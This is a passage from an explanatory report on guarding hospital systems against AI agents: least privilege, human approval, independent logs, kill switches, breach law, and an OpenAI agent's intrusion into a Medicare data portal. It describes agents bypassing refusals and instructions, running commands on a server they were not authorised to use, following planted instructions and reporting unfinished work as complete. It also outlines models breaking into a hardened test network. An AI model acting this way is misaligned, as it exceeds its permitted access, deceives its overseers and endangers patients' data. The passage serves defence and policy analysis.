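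Each agent on the register also needs its own account. If the billing agent shares a nurse's login, the hospital can't tell their actions apart, and IT staff can't restrict or cut off the agent without doing the same to the nurse. But a separate account doesn't limit what the agent can do, so it may still have far too much access.

### Limits on access

Under least privilege, the billing agent would have only the access it needs for the infusion claim. It could read the bowel clinic's notes but not the psychiatrist's, and could send documents only to the insurer. If it followed a planted instruction to email the woman's record elsewhere, the email system would block the message. An outsider could still get the agent to do something it is allowed to do, such as withdraw the appeal.

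The agent also doesn't need to change treatment dates. Without permission to do so, it could not have entered the wrong end date that led to the cancelled infusion. It could still misread the note and put the error in its appeal. AHA's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026), an account of an American Hospital Association conference, describes a real misreading at Intermountain Health, a system of 33 hospitals. A nurse had written about housekeeping staff preparing a room, and an AI tool reported that the care team had "cleaned the patient".

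Access should also end when the task does. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends credentials that expire when the job is complete. If the billing agent's credentials last 30 days, the agent could keep appealing for weeks after a clerk settles the claim by phone. Tying the credentials to the claim's status would work better, but only if the clerk marks the claim as settled.

The directorate's guidance describes an invented company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it installs the agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's access, then changes contracts and approves payments. This sets off no alert because the logs show a trusted agent at work. A billing agent with standing access to health records, claims and email would carry a similar risk.

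Tight limits make more work for the hospital. If the evidence that the woman tried a cheaper medicine is in a letter from her family doctor that the agent can't open, a clerk has to find it. Health record systems may also grant access by job role rather than by patient, in which case the hospital would need extra software to restrict the agent to one person's notes.

### Why an instruction is not an access limit

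A hospital could instead write "do not open psychiatric notes" in the agent's instructions. This is much easier than changing permissions, but nothing forces the model to follow the instruction. Training makes it likely to, but the task and everything the model has read so far also influence its next step. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents "may even bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives".

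With an access limit, the health record system checks the agent's account and blocks it from opening the notes, even if the model misunderstands its instructions or follows planted ones. The limit can fail if the software has a flaw, as the Medicare portal's did, but the hospital can test for flaws and fix them.

Instructions are still worth writing because they can cover what permissions can't, such as having an agent stop and ask a clerk when a document is missing. But a hospital shouldn't rely on instructions alone to prevent serious harm. In Vasudevan and colleagues' experiment, a written guide to consent seems to have helped only a little.

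### Human approval and its limits

Some actions are within an agent's permissions but too consequential for it to take alone. The software can hold these actions until a staff member approves them. For the billing agent, they might include certifying a statement to an insurer, sending records outside the hospital and changing anything about treatment.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) recommends requiring approval for actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse, and says people, not the agent, should decide which actions these are. After the gym-booking case, ASD said human review was particularly important where an agent deals with outside services or affects other users. Much of a billing or scheduling agent's work fits that description.

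Approval works only if the reviewer can see the evidence. A clerk who sees only a short summary and an "approve" button can't tell that the agent falsely certified that the woman took the cheaper medicine. The screen should show that statement beside the note that supports it, or warn that no such note exists. The agent's summary isn't enough, because the agent may report unfinished work as complete.

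The main objection is that approval becomes routine when there are many requests. A clerk who has approved 200 correct appeals in a row has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one. Hospitals have long had this problem with prescribing software that warns about allergies and drug interactions. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were reasonable because the alerts were irrelevant, so the figures are not error rates, but they do show that people get used to dismissing warnings.

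Suppose an agent prepares 500 appeals a day and 10 of them (2%) contain a serious error. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors would let two bad appeals through. If the reviewer became less careful and caught only 30%, seven would get through. A hospital could measure its reviewers by adding a few appeals with known errors to the queue and counting how many they catch.

Careful review also reduces the time saved. If a clerk needs 20 minutes to write an appeal and eight minutes to check one properly, the agent saves 60% of the clerk's time. A one-minute glance would save 95%, but the clerk would probably miss the false statement.

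Reviewing an agent's work can take a lot of staff time. WellSpan Health, a nine-hospital system that mainly serves rural and small communities, has an agent called ANNA that handles more than 140,000 patient calls a month. According to the AHA, a person reviews every interaction before WellSpan lets the agent act more independently. If each review took one minute, reviewing a month's calls would take about 2,300 hours, or roughly 15 full-time staff.

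Most hospitals will therefore have to choose which actions need approval. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* suggests approving every action by an agent that updates patients' medication lists. For an agent that submits prior authorization requests, it suggests alerts about exceptions and a review of the logs afterwards. This is a sensible place to save staff time, since a clerk can often correct a request later. But a review afterwards can't retrieve a psychiatric file the agent has already sent to an insurer, so sending records should still need approval.

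### Starting with little autonomy

With staged autonomy, a hospital lets an agent do more as evidence of its reliability builds up. The billing agent might begin by drafting appeals that nobody sends, while clerks write the real ones. The hospital compares the two sets, then lets the agent submit appeals with approval and later handle simple claims alone.

Such a trial should reveal frequent problems, like opening notes from the wrong clinic, but is less likely to reveal rare ones. Perhaps no one will try to manipulate the agent during those weeks, and the consultant's contract may end long after the trial does.

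The results can also go out of date. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) notes that frequent software updates may change an AI tool's risks. If the supplier replaces the agent's underlying model, the hospital should repeat at least part of the trial. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends evaluating agents continuously and reducing their access and autonomy after failures.

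### Independent logs and a shut-off

A log records which files the agent opened, what it changed and what it sent. A log is independent if the agent can't alter it. In an invented example from the Australian Signals Directorate, an employee asks an agent to install a security update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

HIPAA, the US federal health privacy law, already requires organisations to be able to examine activity in systems that hold patients' information. Aptible, which sells hosting for health software, points out that most software for building agents records the model's inputs and outputs, but that little of it properly records each action the agent takes in other systems. A hospital using such software might have a full transcript of the agent's text but be unable to list everyone who opened a patient's record in a given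 week.

Agents' logs contain a lot of repetitive material, but a few simple alerts would cover much of what the billing agent did wrong:

- It opened notes from a clinic unrelated to the claim.
- It emailed an address the hospital had not used before.
- It acted on a claim that was already settled.

The misread note is harder to catch. The log would record that the agent read a permitted note and then entered a date, and both actions would look normal. Someone would have to read the note again to find the error.

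An alert should lead to action, and the last resort is a shut-off, often called a kill switch. Closing the agent's window may not be enough, because the agent could have other tasks running or scheduled. Cancelling its credentials is more reliable. Staff then need to check what the agent has already done, because switching off the billing agent won't restore the woman's infusion if the wrong end date has reached the scheduling system.

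Two days before Albanese announced the Medicare breach, Bruce (2026) reported in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* that Parkview Health and others now design the shut-off before they launch an AI tool. Adding one later may be harder. Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems can’t easily ‘turn off’ gen AI after production* contrasts hospital AI with a personal chatbot, which people can just stop using. If a billing office has moved its clerks to other work, unpaid claims will pile up when the hospital shuts off the agent, unless it has kept a manual alternative.

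It may also be unclear when to use the switch. In an article on Rush, a Chicago health system that is introducing agents, the AMA notes that agents "don't fail all at once" as older software does. A hospital could set a limit in advance, such as a certain number of wrong submissions in a week, and have the software automatically reduce the agent's permissions when the agent reaches it.

### What the main guidance recommends

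The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance is the most detailed on agents. The directorate wrote it with security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom and published it on 1 May 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026). That was seven weeks before the OpenAI agent entered the Medicare portal. The guidance is advisory and covers agents in any industry, so it applies to hospital administration as well as clinical work.

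One of its recommendations, that organisations use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", is much stricter than current practice in hospitals. An agent that reads a patient's diagnosis to support a claim is handling sensitive information, so a strict reading would rule out the billing agent. The agencies also suggest considering whether a repetitive process could be simplified or dropped instead of automated. That is good advice for a hospital's own forms, but a hospital can't drop a form that an insurer requires.

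The best-known American guidance on AI in hospitals is *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, by the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a clinician-led group that includes industry. The guidance covers administrative and operational tools as well as clinical ones, according to the National Law Review's *Joint Commission Releases Guidance for AI in Health Care* (2025). *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, describes it as non-binding and lists its main subjects, including governance, privacy, data security, reporting of safety events, and assessment of risk and bias.

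CHAI followed the guidance in 2026 with "playbooks" on putting it into practice, and the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification on 1 June. Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey said on 29 July that it was the first health system to earn the certification, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *15 Joint Commission moves in 2026* (2026).

The certification assesses how a hospital governs and monitors its AI and trains its staff. It does not certify products, as Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* explains. So a certificate suggests that a hospital has a process for reviewing its billing agent, but it doesn't show that the agent has the right permissions.

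The Health Sector Coordinating Council, a US industry body that works with the government to protect health care infrastructure, previewed a series of guides on AI cybersecurity in November 2025. Its guidance is also voluntary. The planned subjects included governance and risks from outside suppliers, both broad enough to cover administrative agents.

Joyce and colleagues, most of whom work at Duke University's health policy institute, focus on clinical tools. They recommend a searchable inventory, a named person accountable for each tool, and a plan for pausing it in an emergency. These measures would suit a billing agent equally well. They also note that many administrative tools are outside the US Food and Drug Administration's authority, and sometimes outside federal AI regulation entirely. This leaves hospitals to set many of their own rules for administrative agents, which they are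 adopting first.

Voluntary guidance also leaves some basic questions open. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, write that it is unclear in the United States who should set the rules for medical AI, check the models and pay when something goes wrong.

### What hospitals say they do

UCHealth, a health system in Colorado, has described one of the fuller sets of guardrails. It uses agents for administrative documentation, patient flow, billing and scheduling, according to *Kill switches, guardrails* (2026), an article from Becker's Hospital Review. The agents have strict permissions and no access to ordering. UCHealth also keeps full audit logs, monitors the agents' performance on live dashboards and has a kill switch that can stop them immediately.

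Richard Zane, UCHealth's chief medical and innovation officer, said agents can start in a "shadow-like mode" and earn autonomy once they prove accurate. Other AI tools at UCHealth can prepare an order, but a clinician has to accept it. Zane attributed this limit to regulation, liability and culture rather than to what the models can do, so it may loosen as those three factors change.

Keeping agents away from ordering is a simple and valuable rule, but it doesn't protect patients from every administrative error. The woman with Crohn's disease would still have lost her infusion, because the error was in her claim, not in an order.

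Yale New Haven Health in Connecticut requires human involvement in all AI tools that support clinical decisions and diagnosis. For administrative tools, staff check the output extensively at first. If a model then exceeds the hospital's benchmarks, it may act autonomously with periodic audits. This saves more staff time than requiring human approval indefinitely, but an error could go unnoticed until the next audit.

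CommonSpirit Health, which has 150 hospitals, relies on a committee of 25 people from technology, clinical care, ethics, finance and other areas. The committee has rejected 17 proposed uses of AI, and the system uses 260 AI tools, according to the AHA. CommonSpirit also dropped the supplier of an AI note-taking tool that couldn't meet its requirements for patient data.

Daniel Barchi, CommonSpirit's chief information officer, nevertheless warns against treating AI as uniquely dangerous. The dashboard that tracks the 260 tools also displays the number of people who died in North American hospital car parks and garages the previous year, which was 120. Barchi is right that hospitals accept many other risks, but the comparison is less useful because harm from AI is harder to count than deaths in car parks.

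Other health systems are waiting to use agents. Hoag, a California system with two hospitals, had none in use when *Kill switches, guardrails* appeared in April. Kathy Azeez-Narain, its chief digital and customer innovation officer, said she would be "skeptical" of leaders who claimed to have fully deployed agents, because the oversight this requires didn't broadly exist yet.

These executives are describing their own hospitals, and they give no figures for how often a guardrail stopped an agent or failed. Their accounts are good evidence of what a large health system considers feasible, but not of how well the guardrails work.

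### Small and rural hospitals

A small hospital can't copy CommonSpirit's committee of 25, and may have nobody whose job is to read an agent's logs. The AMA's article on Rush warns that deploying an agent can consume resources quickly and sometimes unexpectedly. Joyce and colleagues worry that a shortage of money and AI expertise will widen the gap between health systems.

WellSpan's experience suggests that hospitals serving rural areas can manage AI if they build up slowly. WellSpan began five years ago with one tool to help radiologists and now has 21. Its chief operating officer, Kasey Paulus, advises community hospitals to start with low-risk uses that bring quick results. But WellSpan can spread the cost of oversight over nine hospitals, which an independent rural hospital can't do.

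Some guardrails take much less work than others. A register can be a spreadsheet. Giving an agent its own account, keeping it away from orders and setting an end date are mostly one-off decisions, though the software has to allow them. Human approval and log reviews need staff every day. A small hospital would probably do best to buy an agent with a narrow task and tight permissions, and leave out any feature it can't supervise.

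Outside help could fill some of the gaps. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, said the guidance and playbooks should be usable by hospitals "no matter their resource level" (CHAI, 2025). Hospitals could also share test results, as the more than 25 children's health systems in the KidsX consortium might do. A rural hospital could then learn from another's trial of the same billing agent, though it would still have to check its own permissions.

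States are spending federal rural health funds on deploying AI, and Bettelheim reports that some, including Utah and Missouri, are also focusing on risk management and security training. Hospitals in states that pay only for the tools may end up with agents they can't afford to supervise.

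## How exposed are health data systems to agents from outside?

A hospital can restrict its own agents, but it has no such control over agents that other people run. OpenAI's agent reached Services Australia's server over the internet, which it could do whether or not the agency had bought any AI. Every health body with a public website can be reached the same way.

Outside agents have different purposes. Some are looking up a fact, as OpenAI's was, and cause trouble only when they try to get around an obstacle. Some work for criminals, and others act for patients who want their own test results or an appointment. Their requests can look similar, so it is hard for a health organization to keep out intruders without also turning away patients.

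Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. In most cases they used basic methods, such as logging in with exposed credentials. A health organization's risk therefore probably depends much more on how well it protects its systems than on whether it uses AI.

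### What an outside agent might find

Health organisations run several kinds of system that outsiders can reach over the internet.

| System | What it holds | What should protect private records | How the protection can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics portal | Totals and averages, sometimes in very detailed tables | The records are on a different system | The portal's server stores a password for that system |
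| Patient portal | A patient's results, messages, prescriptions and appointments | A login, plus a check that each record belongs to that patient | Someone steals the password, or the check is missing |
| Insurer portal | Members' coverage, claims and authorization requests | A login for staff at each hospital or clinic | One clinic's login opens many people's details |
| Data interface (API) | Whatever the connected programs exchange, up to full records | A digital key that limits what each program can read | The key gives too much access, or a programmer leaves it in public code |

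A patient portal should check that a user has logged in and that she is allowed to see each record she opens. Suppose a woman logs in and opens a blood test whose web address ends in 4821, then changes the number to 4822, which is another patient's test. A portal that checks only her login will show her the result. A similar gap in the Australian gym's booking system let an AI assistant cancel another member's reservation. Few patients would think of changing the number, but an agent looking for a way round an obstacle might, and it could try thousands of numbers.

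Data interfaces make large losses of records easier because they are designed for use by programs. An agent with a working key could copy 36,000 records in an hour at ten records a second.

Even the agency that runs a statistics portal may be unclear about which parts of it are public. Shortly after Albanese announced the Medicare breach, Martin (2026) reported in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* that the portal's archived code directed visitors to an address that needed no login. Some security researchers therefore questioned whether the agent had needed to hack anything. OpenAI's later account makes an innocent explanation hard to sustain, because it describes the agent running commands on the server and writing files there, which an ordinary request for a report doesn't do. The researchers' finding still matters for other agencies, because a visitor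 can't always tell whether an address is open by design or by mistake.

### Why aggregate data is not harmless

An intruder who reaches aggregate data learns much less than one who reaches patients' records, but access to the server that holds the data can still cause harm.

The server may provide a way into more sensitive systems. A statistics portal might connect to an internal database to update its tables, using a password stored in its settings. Anyone who can read the settings can try that password on the database. iTnews' *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal* suggests that this kind of access may explain the Australian government's alarm, although officials have reported no sign of a wider compromise.

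An intruder who can write files may also be able to change published figures. OpenAI's agent is known only to have created files of its own, but an agent that overwrote a spending table could mislead officials who use it to set a budget. The change might go unnoticed longer than a theft of records, because no patient would complain. The agency can protect itself by keeping the original figures elsewhere and regularly comparing the public copy with them.

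Very detailed tables can also identify people. Agencies often hide small counts to prevent this, but a visitor may be able to work them out. For example, a table might show that 41 patients in a district of four towns take an HIV medicine. Three towns have 12, 17 and 11 patients, and the agency has hidden the figure for the fourth. Subtraction shows that the fourth town has one patient. If the table also gives age and sex, neighbours may know who it is. An agent could run thousands of such subtractions across a portal's tables, including combinations the agency never thought to check.

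### The 2016 release of Medicare billing data

Australia had already learned how hard it is to make health data anonymous. On 1 August 2016, the federal health department published a large set of Medicare and medicine billing records on a public website, according to the privacy commissioner's report, *Publication of MBS/PBS data* (OAIC, 2018). The department released the data deliberately, after removing or encrypting the details it thought would identify people.

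*The simple process of re-identifying patients in public health records* (Teague, Culnane and Rubinstein, 2017) describes the release as a billion lines of data on about 2.9 million people, roughly 10% of the population. That is an average of about 345 lines per person. The records ran from 1984 to 2014 and included each patient's year of birth and gender, according to iTnews' *Health open data bungle meant Aussies could be identified*.

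The three researchers, then at the University of Melbourne, first looked at the ID numbers of doctors and other providers, which the department had encrypted. They found that they could easily reverse the encryption using only public information, and described the problem in a paper dated 8 September 2016, *Deanonymizing the Medicare Benefits Schedule (MBS) and Pharmaceutical Benefits Schedule (PBS) dataset*. At that stage they had not decrypted any patient's ID number, as they said later that month in *Understanding the maths is crucial for protecting privacy*.

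In December 2017, Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague showed in *Health Data in an Open World* that they could identify patients without breaking any encryption, by matching the records to facts already known about a person. "A few mundane facts often suffice to isolate an individual", they write, and public information was enough to put names to some of the records.

A few publicly known facts can be enough to identify a person's record. Suppose a newspaper has mentioned a politician's year of birth, the month she had a baby and the month of her knee operation. The data would include roughly 18,000 women born in that year. If one in 300 of them gave birth in the right month, 60 remain. If one in 1,000 of those had a knee operation in the right month, the expected number of other women who match all three facts is 0.06. A matching record would therefore probably be hers, and a second child's month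 of birth would make it almost certain. Whoever found it could read the rest of her billing history, including treatment she had never made public.

The case shows that officials can misjudge what is safe to publish. It is not evidence that the Medicare portal's totals identify anyone, because the data in this case were individual records with the names removed. There is no easy remedy. Culnane and colleagues found that making the data less precise, or adding random changes, made identification gradually harder but also made the data much less useful for research.

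In 2016 this matching took three specialists. Today an agent that can search the news and write code could probably do much of it. An agency deciding what to publish should therefore assume that someone will try to match every record.

### What current models can do against a defended network

The strongest evidence about break-ins comes from AISI, the UK institute that also tested Claude Mythos 5. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which AISI published on 1 December 2026, reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network without human help.

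The network, called Zero Energy, belongs to an imaginary company that does sensitive research. It has three separately administered groups of Windows computers, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and attack-detection software on each machine, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). Earlier test networks had a weakness built in for the models to find, but AISI deliberately put none in this one. Each model started on a computer connected to the network, without a company account. It had to obtain a scrambled copy of the research administrator's password, which would give it control of the research computers.

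*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's fastest run took five hours and cost about $50.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

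Besides running existing hacking tools, the two successful models formed and tested theories about how the defences worked, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier networks.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack:

- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe what the public versions would do.
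- Nobody was responding to alerts.
- The software patches dated from before September 2026, and a Windows feature that protects passwords was off.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as computers inside the network. They could reach protected services without first breaking into the machines that faced outwards.

Because of the router mistake, the test is weaker evidence of whether a model can get into a network from the internet than of what it can do once it is partly inside.

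Results on real products are more mixed. The security company Irregular asked models to find previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and on 39% of the hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite", so a well-made product can still withstand GPT-6 Astra.

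### Hospitals with old software

Zero Energy was also harder to attack than many real networks. Zorz notes that it had no real users for an attacker to trick and no "legacy clutter", meaning old systems that an organisation has never removed. Hospitals tend to have a lot of both. A scanner may work well for 15 years while the version of Windows that controls it stops getting security updates after ten. Replacing the scanner is expensive, and the hospital may need the manufacturer's approval to change the scanner's software.

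Health data systems were vulnerable to outside attack long before AI agents. In 2017 the WannaCry malware disrupted English hospitals by exploiting a Windows flaw for which Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier.

A hospital in this position may learn more from an easier test. AISI reported in April that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an attack on its simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the attack's 32 steps. Most criminals can't use a leading model with its safeguards off, but they can remove the safeguards from an open-weight one. AISI's 2025 tests found that open-weight models were six to ten months behind the leading ones at hacking, and later tests found a smaller gap. If the gap stayed at ten months or less, an open-weight model would match the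 April result by February 2027. However, AISI warns that its finding doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the leading models' most recent jumps in ability.

Attackers are already using such models. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributes the rise mainly to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses.

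Familiar defences still work against these attacks, but hospitals now take a greater risk by leaving an old flaw unfixed, even if nobody has bothered to exploit it before. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, making this point about "vulnerabilities that have been tolerated for far too long". A human attacker might decide that a small rural hospital isn't worth a week's work, but an attempt at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 needs only a modest chance of a ransom to pay for itself.

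### Patients' assistants need a way in

A hospital that blocked all automated access would also block AI assistants acting for patients. A patient might want an assistant to collect her test results from three clinics, explain them and book a follow-up. This could save hours of work for someone who is very ill or who looks after a sick parent.

US officials, financiers and technology executives have spent a year campaigning to persuade Americans to manage their care and medical records with apps and AI tools, according to *AI, tech leaders are lobbying Trump health officials in a government-run chat room*, an October 2026 KFF Health News article published by CBS News. The article also reports that the companies have had an unusual chance to push the health department towards loose regulation of AI health apps, with the government paying for their services as it pays doctors. The firms that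 promote patient access also hope to profit from it, though that doesn't make the access less useful to patients.

In November, a new federal privacy rule set terms for sharing health data with apps. In *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*, Hughes (2026) reports that the health department says the rule will also get patients their records faster.

How the assistant gets in makes a big difference to safety. If the patient gives it her portal password, it can do everything she can, and the hospital can't tell the two apart. With a data interface, the process can be much safer:

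1. The assistant sends the patient to the hospital's own login page.
2. She logs in there and chooses what to share, such as test results but not messages.
3. The hospital gives the assistant a key that works only for those items.
4. She or the hospital can cancel the key at any time without changing her password.

This limits what the assistant can reach, but the hospital has no control over what happens to the results after the assistant has them.

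Blocking automated traffic would also hurt hospitals. The agents that OpenAI is testing fill in forms on insurers' portals, so an insurer that blocked every agent would send that work back to clerks. On statistics sites, a ban could encourage the behaviour it was meant to stop, since the agents that Cable and colleagues traced looked for other routes when direct requests failed. An agency could avoid some of these encounters by offering its most requested figures as a simple download. This wouldn't stop a criminal, but it might be enough for an agent like OpenAI's, which was only looking for a number.

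### Which defences are worth having?

Patching removes flaws that attackers already know about. After AISI's result, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. That is difficult for a hospital, which has to check that an update won't break its pharmacy software. It would be sensible to apply that target to internet-facing systems and allow longer for the rest. Patching can't fix a flaw that nobody has reported, and the models in AISI's test devised some techniques of their own. But the attacks the NCSC describes used known weaknesses, so patching should still prevent many of them.

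Separation limits the damage when patching fails. A public statistics server should hold only the published tables, with no patient records and no password for any system that has them. The internal system can send new tables to the server, and the server never needs to connect back. An intruder who took complete control of the server could deface the website or change the figures, but would have no route to a patient's record. This protection holds however clever the intruder is, provided the separation is real. Zero Energy's three groups of computers were separate but still on one connected network, and the models reached the research group every time.

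Hospitals can also limit the connections of old equipment they can't update. For example, they can put a scanner on a part of the network where it can exchange data only with the image archive. That is usually cheaper than buying a new scanner, though staff have to find out which connections the scanner needs.

A patient portal can't be separated so completely, because its purpose is to show people their records. The hospital depends instead on strong logins, checking every request against the patient's identity and noticing unusual behaviour.

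Repeated refusals are a useful warning sign. A portal might slow a visitor after 20 refused requests in ten minutes and cut the visitor off after 100. OpenAI's agent met several refusals at the Medicare portal, so a rule like this might have stopped it. The response has to be automatic, because GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took little more than five hours. The rule would miss an intruder with a stolen password, who may never be refused. It would also miss an agent that spreads its requests across several go-between services. A strict limit would lock out patients who have forgotten their passwords.

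AI companies could watch for the same warning sign in their own agents' activity. They have an advantage over the websites because they know what each agent is supposed to be doing.

Developers could also have their agents identify themselves by attaching a digital signature to each request. A website can check the signature much as a browser checks that a bank's site is genuine. The website could then set different limits for a known company's agents, and its operators would know whom to contact about a problem. Criminals won't sign their requests, and a signature doesn't prove that an agent will behave well. Signatures would be most useful for dealing with a stray research agent from a large company, which is what Services Australia faced.

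Some health bodies may eventually use AI to defend themselves. The UK government is trying out leading models for this purpose across the public sector, according to *When AI Leaves the Lab*. But Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers. Attackers don't much mind if an agent crashes a server by mistake, but a hospital can't take that risk with the system that holds its patients' prescriptions.

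The cheapest improvement is to monitor the inbox for reported flaws. Services Australia took longer to find OpenAI's email than GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed to take over AISI's network. An agency could publish a dedicated address for security reports and have each message alert someone on call. That person also needs the authority to act. Services Australia did not start testing the flaw until after the weekend, though taking the statistics portal offline for those days would have inconvenienced only a few researchers.

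## Who must report, and who is liable, when an agent reaches health data?

Data breach laws in the United States and Australia require whoever holds patients' records, or handles them for someone else, to report breaches. An outsider that breaks in has no such duty, even if it is a large AI company. The laws also apply only to information about identifiable people, which OpenAI's agent is not known to have reached. So OpenAI's slow notice to Services Australia does not seem to have broken these laws.

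It is much less certain who would have to pay if an agent harmed a patient, because courts have barely begun to consider AI agents.

### What the two laws require

The American rules come from HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. They bind "covered entities" (mainly hospitals, clinicians and health insurers) and "business associates" (companies that handle patients' information for covered entities). The rules protect health information that can be tied to a person. If someone obtains this information in a way HIPAA doesn't permit, the law presumes a breach unless the organisation can show otherwise through a risk assessment, according to Recording Law's *Reporting HIPAA Breaches*.

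Australia's notifiable data breaches scheme is part of the Privacy Act and covers all kinds of personal information. According to the privacy regulator's guide, OAIC's *Notifiable Data Breach (NDB) Scheme*, it binds federal agencies, businesses with an annual turnover above A$3 million and private health providers of any size. It generally excludes state authorities, so it usually does not apply to a state's public hospitals.

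| | HIPAA | Australia's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Unencrypted health information about identifiable people | Personal information about anyone |
| Harm | The law presumes a breach, which a risk assessment can rebut | Serious harm to at least one person must be likely |
| Who must report | The covered entity; a business associate reports to the covered entity | The organisation that holds the information |
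| Whom they must tell | The people affected, the US health department and sometimes the media | The people affected and the privacy regulator |
| When the clock starts | When the organisation knew, or would have known with reasonable diligence | When the organisation has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach |
| Time allowed | No unreasonable delay, and at most 60 days | 30 days to assess the suspicion, then notice "as soon as practicable" |

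An organisation must take all reasonable steps to finish its assessment within 30 days, but this limit "is not a hard stop", according to Allens (2018), an Australian law firm. The regulator still wants organisations to treat 30 days as a maximum, because the risk to people tends to grow with time.

A hospital's own agent could trigger either law even with no intruder involved. The OAIC's examples of unauthorised access include an employee browsing sensitive customer records for no legitimate purpose. A billing agent that opens psychiatric notes unrelated to the claim it is processing is doing much the same thing, although the OAIC had people in mind. HIPAA's exemption for encrypted data probably wouldn't apply, because an agent with a valid login receives the notes in readable form.

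HIPAA also makes an exception where the organisation believes in good faith that the wrong recipient could not have kept the information, according to Accountable's *45 CFR 164.400 Explained*. An organisation would find it hard to argue this about an AI agent whose software saves a transcript of everything it reads.

### The Medicare breach under Australian law

Most of what OpenAI says its model retrieved would not normally be personal information. The credentials are less clear, because a password that opened a system holding patients' records might have given Services Australia grounds to suspect a breach. OpenAI publicly listed credentials among the retrieved items on 28 September, so a 30-day period starting then would have ended on 28 October.

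If the agent had reached patients' records and serious harm was likely, Services Australia would have had to tell the patients and the regulator. OpenAI probably would not have had to report the intrusion. The Privacy Act can cover foreign companies that do business in Australia, as OpenAI does, but the reporting duty depends on who holds the information, and Services Australia held the records. If OpenAI's logs had kept a copy, OpenAI would have held that copy and might have had to report a later theft from the logs, but still not its own agent's intrusion.

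When an Australian organisation sends personal information to a foreign company, the scheme generally treats the organisation as still holding that information. If a hospital's American AI supplier lost patient records, the hospital would have to assess the breach and notify its patients.

Services Australia has often been slow to report its own breaches. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* quotes a federal audit which found that the agency took 50 or more days after learning of a breach to tell the regulator in 117 of 165 cases (71%) from 2018–19 to 2024–25. By comparison, OpenAI emailed Services Australia 29 days after its own security team had the Medicare incident on file.

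That doesn't excuse OpenAI. The 50 days alone also don't prove that the agency broke the law, since some assessments may reasonably take more than 30. But an internal audit in September 2023 had found that Services Australia was missing the 30-day limit. The agency said within a month that it had acted on the recommendations, but the federal auditor did not check whether it had.

The regulator enforces these duties. A company called Datateks took 206 days to report an incident after learning of it, according to MinterEllison's *Determining an 'eligible data breach'*. The privacy commissioner found that Datateks had broken both the duty to assess the breach quickly and the duty to report it.

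The auditor also found a gap like the one in the OpenAI case. When criminals steal Medicare numbers from a company, Services Australia has no power to make the company notify it. The auditor recommended that the government consider arrangements for timely notice, which might need a new law. Such a law wouldn't cover a break-in like OpenAI's, in which no Medicare numbers are known to have leaked.

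### If the agent had reached American patients' records

If an OpenAI agent had opened identifiable records at a US hospital, with the same dates as in the Medicare case, OpenAI's duties would depend on whether the company was working for that hospital.

If the agent was doing the hospital's billing under contract, OpenAI would be a business associate. The federal rule, eCFR's *Notification by a business associate*, would require it to notify the hospital "without unreasonable delay" and no later than 60 days after discovering the breach. A business associate discovers a breach on the first day it knows of it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. The knowledge of any employee or officer counts, except that of the person who committed the breach.

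OpenAI sent its notice on 9 September, US time. Whether that was within 60 days depends on the date of discovery.

| Date of discovery | Reason for using it | 60-day limit | Notice on 9 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 June | A diligent company would have noticed at once | 17 August | 23 days late |
| 11 July | The latest-starting clock that would have run out on the day of the notice | 9 September | Just in time |
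| 11 August | The security team had the incident on file | 10 October | 31 days early |

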